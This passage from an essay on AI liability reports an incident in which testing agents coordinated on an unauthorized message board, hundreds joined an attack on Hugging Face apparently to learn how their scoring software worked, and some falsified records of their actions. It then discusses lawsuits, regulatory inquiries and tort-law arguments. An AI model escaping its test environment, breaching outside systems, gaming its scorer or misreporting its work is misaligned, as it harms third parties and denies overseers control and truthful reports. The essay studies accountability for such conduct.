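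On August 26, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an independent assessment. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent six days at OpenAI, and METR took no payment for the work. The researchers found that more than 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 then joined the attack, apparently to learn how the software that scored their test worked. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of what they had done.

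This was far more detail than companies in the earlier cases usually gave the public without a court order, and it came out within weeks. But the assessment mainly covered July 7 to 13, and agents had used such message boards since May. It did not determine when OpenAI first knew that the agents were misbehaving. The researchers also could not question the internal model, which had taken part in 95 percent of the attack activity, according to a senator's letter that MeriTalk quotes.

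Hugging Face had the clearest right to sue for the rest. The intruders had accessed five sets of its customer data (SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*). But its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a lawsuit. He instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power (Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*).

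Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that the agents had not attacked, sued OpenAI instead. It filed in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29 (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's laws against hacking and unfair business practices. It is asking for a court order that would stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission, and it is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

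LASST says the attack harmed it by forcing it to "divert resources from its normal activities" to educate regulators and the public, according to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*. This theory has a real chance in California, where the highest court ruled in 2023 that an organization can sometimes sue under the unfair-practices law if it spent resources countering a threat to its existing mission. It would be much weaker in federal court because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a group cannot create standing simply by spending money to oppose something.

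The complaint revealed little about the attack because it relied on OpenAI's own account, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). If the case survives, LASST's lawyers could ask when OpenAI's staff first noticed the message boards and why the tests continued. A California law would help them at trial by barring OpenAI from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own.

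California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then brought his own case in November. He argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. According to SGGP, his complaint adds the allegation that OpenAI had told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public.

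Some of the other incidents may have been trivial, and the lawsuit's claims are only allegations. Still, judging by the number, even a company that publishes a detailed report on its worst incident may leave out many others. OpenAI gave investigators the number before the state sued, so it came from the investigation rather than discovery. The lawsuit then made it public.

People who fear another attack like the one on Hugging Face can cite that attack as evidence. LASST's complaint also lists other incidents, including attacks on the software library RubyGems and on Australian government websites, to argue that OpenAI's agents will probably break out again. Nobody could make that argument about the invented weapons test.

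Other plaintiffs are asking for much more. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further, according to Lotz. The nonprofit Public Citizen and other groups have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt development, arguing that the companies cannot adequately control their systems, according to Sostav, a Russian news site. The plaintiffs will probably need strong evidence of what could go wrong to get such an order, and much of that evidence is in the companies' files.

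### The Senate and the FTC ask for documents

On September 9, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions. He asked for documents and for every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised test environments or outside systems. He also accused OpenAI of knowing that the agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue, which goes further than METR's assessment. In response, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the detailed report the company had already published, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

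Hawley's deadline was October 1, and it is unclear whether OpenAI met it. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that House members had asked for the company's internal incident logs by August 24, and that it provided only some of them, a week late. A company risks much less by ignoring a letter from Congress than by ignoring a subpoena. But members of Congress can publish what they receive, as Representative Bliley did with Liggett's documents in 1997.

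The FTC confirmed its own investigation on September 30. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, and on October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae reports that the October demands were more than 50 pages long for each company and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. By early November the FTC had not announced a case against either company.

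The agency's investigation also includes METR, which may help the agency check what the companies tell it. But if investigators can also look for evidence in a voluntary assessment, a developer may let the next outside researchers see less.

According to Infobae, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. This is hard to reconcile with METR's account of agents using an unauthorized message board, though the two could be describing different things. An agent might, for example, follow an instruction to get the highest possible score by breaking into a server. Outsiders can't settle the question without the logs.

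### What reaches federal court

The weapons test is an extreme case, but AI lawsuits in general do not match the harms people report. Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, a study published in July, examined 559 federal court opinions involving AI, dating from 2006 to April 2026. They sorted the opinions by topic:

| Topic | Opinions |
|---|---|
| Use of AI in legal proceedings, such as a lawyer's AI-written filing | 217 |
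| Intellectual property | 135 |
| Consumer protection | 86 |
| Data protection | 43 |
| Negligence and other harmful conduct | 38 |
| Discrimination and equity | 22 |
| Anti-competitive conduct | 18 |

Of the 342 opinions that were not about the use of AI in court, only 38, or 11 percent, were mainly about negligence or other harmful conduct. Some of those had little to do with safety. In one, a company complained that another had used its AI service without paying.

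Yu and Hutson compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. About a quarter of its incidents (261) concerned unsafe or failing AI systems, and another 84 concerned disinformation, surveillance and influence on a large scale. Neither group had a clear counterpart in the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance made up 15 percent of the incidents but were the main topic of only 22 opinions. Yu and Hutson suggest this is partly because plaintiffs often have to prove that the discrimination was intentional, which is especially hard when an algorithm made the decision. They also conclude that near-misses are unlikely to reach court, because courts usually require a concrete injury.

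The gap is probably smaller than it appears. The database sorts incidents by what went wrong, while the study sorts opinions by legal claim, so a crash caused by faulty software could count as a system failure in the database and negligence in the study. Cases that settle early may leave no opinion, and the families' suits against OpenAI are mostly in state courts, which the study did not cover. GPT-5 labeled most of the opinions, although its labels closely matched human readers' labels in a check of 50.

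The study is better evidence of which laws plaintiffs can use. In about 14 of the opinions, investors alleged securities fraud or misleading claims about what AI could do. Investors already have a way to sue a company that exaggerates its model's abilities, but they have had much less practice suing one that plays down a dangerous ability.

### Can lawsuits warn people in time?

In *When All Else Fails* (2007), the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that lawsuits can be better than regulators at finding out about dangerous products. A manufacturer usually knows more about its product than anyone else, and an agency with a small budget depends heavily on what the company chooses to report. Plaintiffs' lawyers can earn a large fee by finding what the company left out, and a judge can make it answer them. Bilott's case against DuPont fits her argument, since the EPA learned of the 1981 pregnancy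 results from his documents.

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, make a related case for AI. Tort law, which lets injured people sue those who harmed them, already applies to developers, so it can fill part of the gap until Congress passes safety rules. They also think many courts in different states are harder for an industry to influence than a single agency. One of their examples was a company whose model writes a computer worm that escapes from a test environment. Two years later, OpenAI's agents really did escape from one.

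But they would choose regulation if they could have only one. Lawsuits can take years or decades, and victims may never learn that AI played a part in what happened to them. Like Casper and colleagues, they suggest a legal duty to document risks, in case fear of lawsuits discourages documentation.

The strongest objection is that a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion, and its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $100 million. A precaution that removes the danger for $500 million a year would be well worth it for society, but a company that cares only about money won't pay for it.

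The United States has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power since 1957 by requiring insurance and capping what operators owe after an accident. *Catastrophic Liability* points out that such a cap does not limit the damage.

If the first harm were a catastrophe, discovery would also come too late to serve as a warning. Lawsuits over cigarettes, C8 and Vioxx could help later users because those products injured people one at a time over many years. If the first serious misuse of an AI model killed a million people, the developer's test results might help investigators explain what had happened, but there would have been no earlier victim whose lawsuit could have revealed them.

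This objection is weaker if smaller incidents come first. An agent that breaks into one company's servers may reveal the same weakness that could later let thousands of agents shut down a power grid. That company would have an injury to sue over, and could use the lawsuit to obtain the developer's safety tests while there was still time to act on them. But it might accept computing power as compensation instead of suing, as Hugging Face did.
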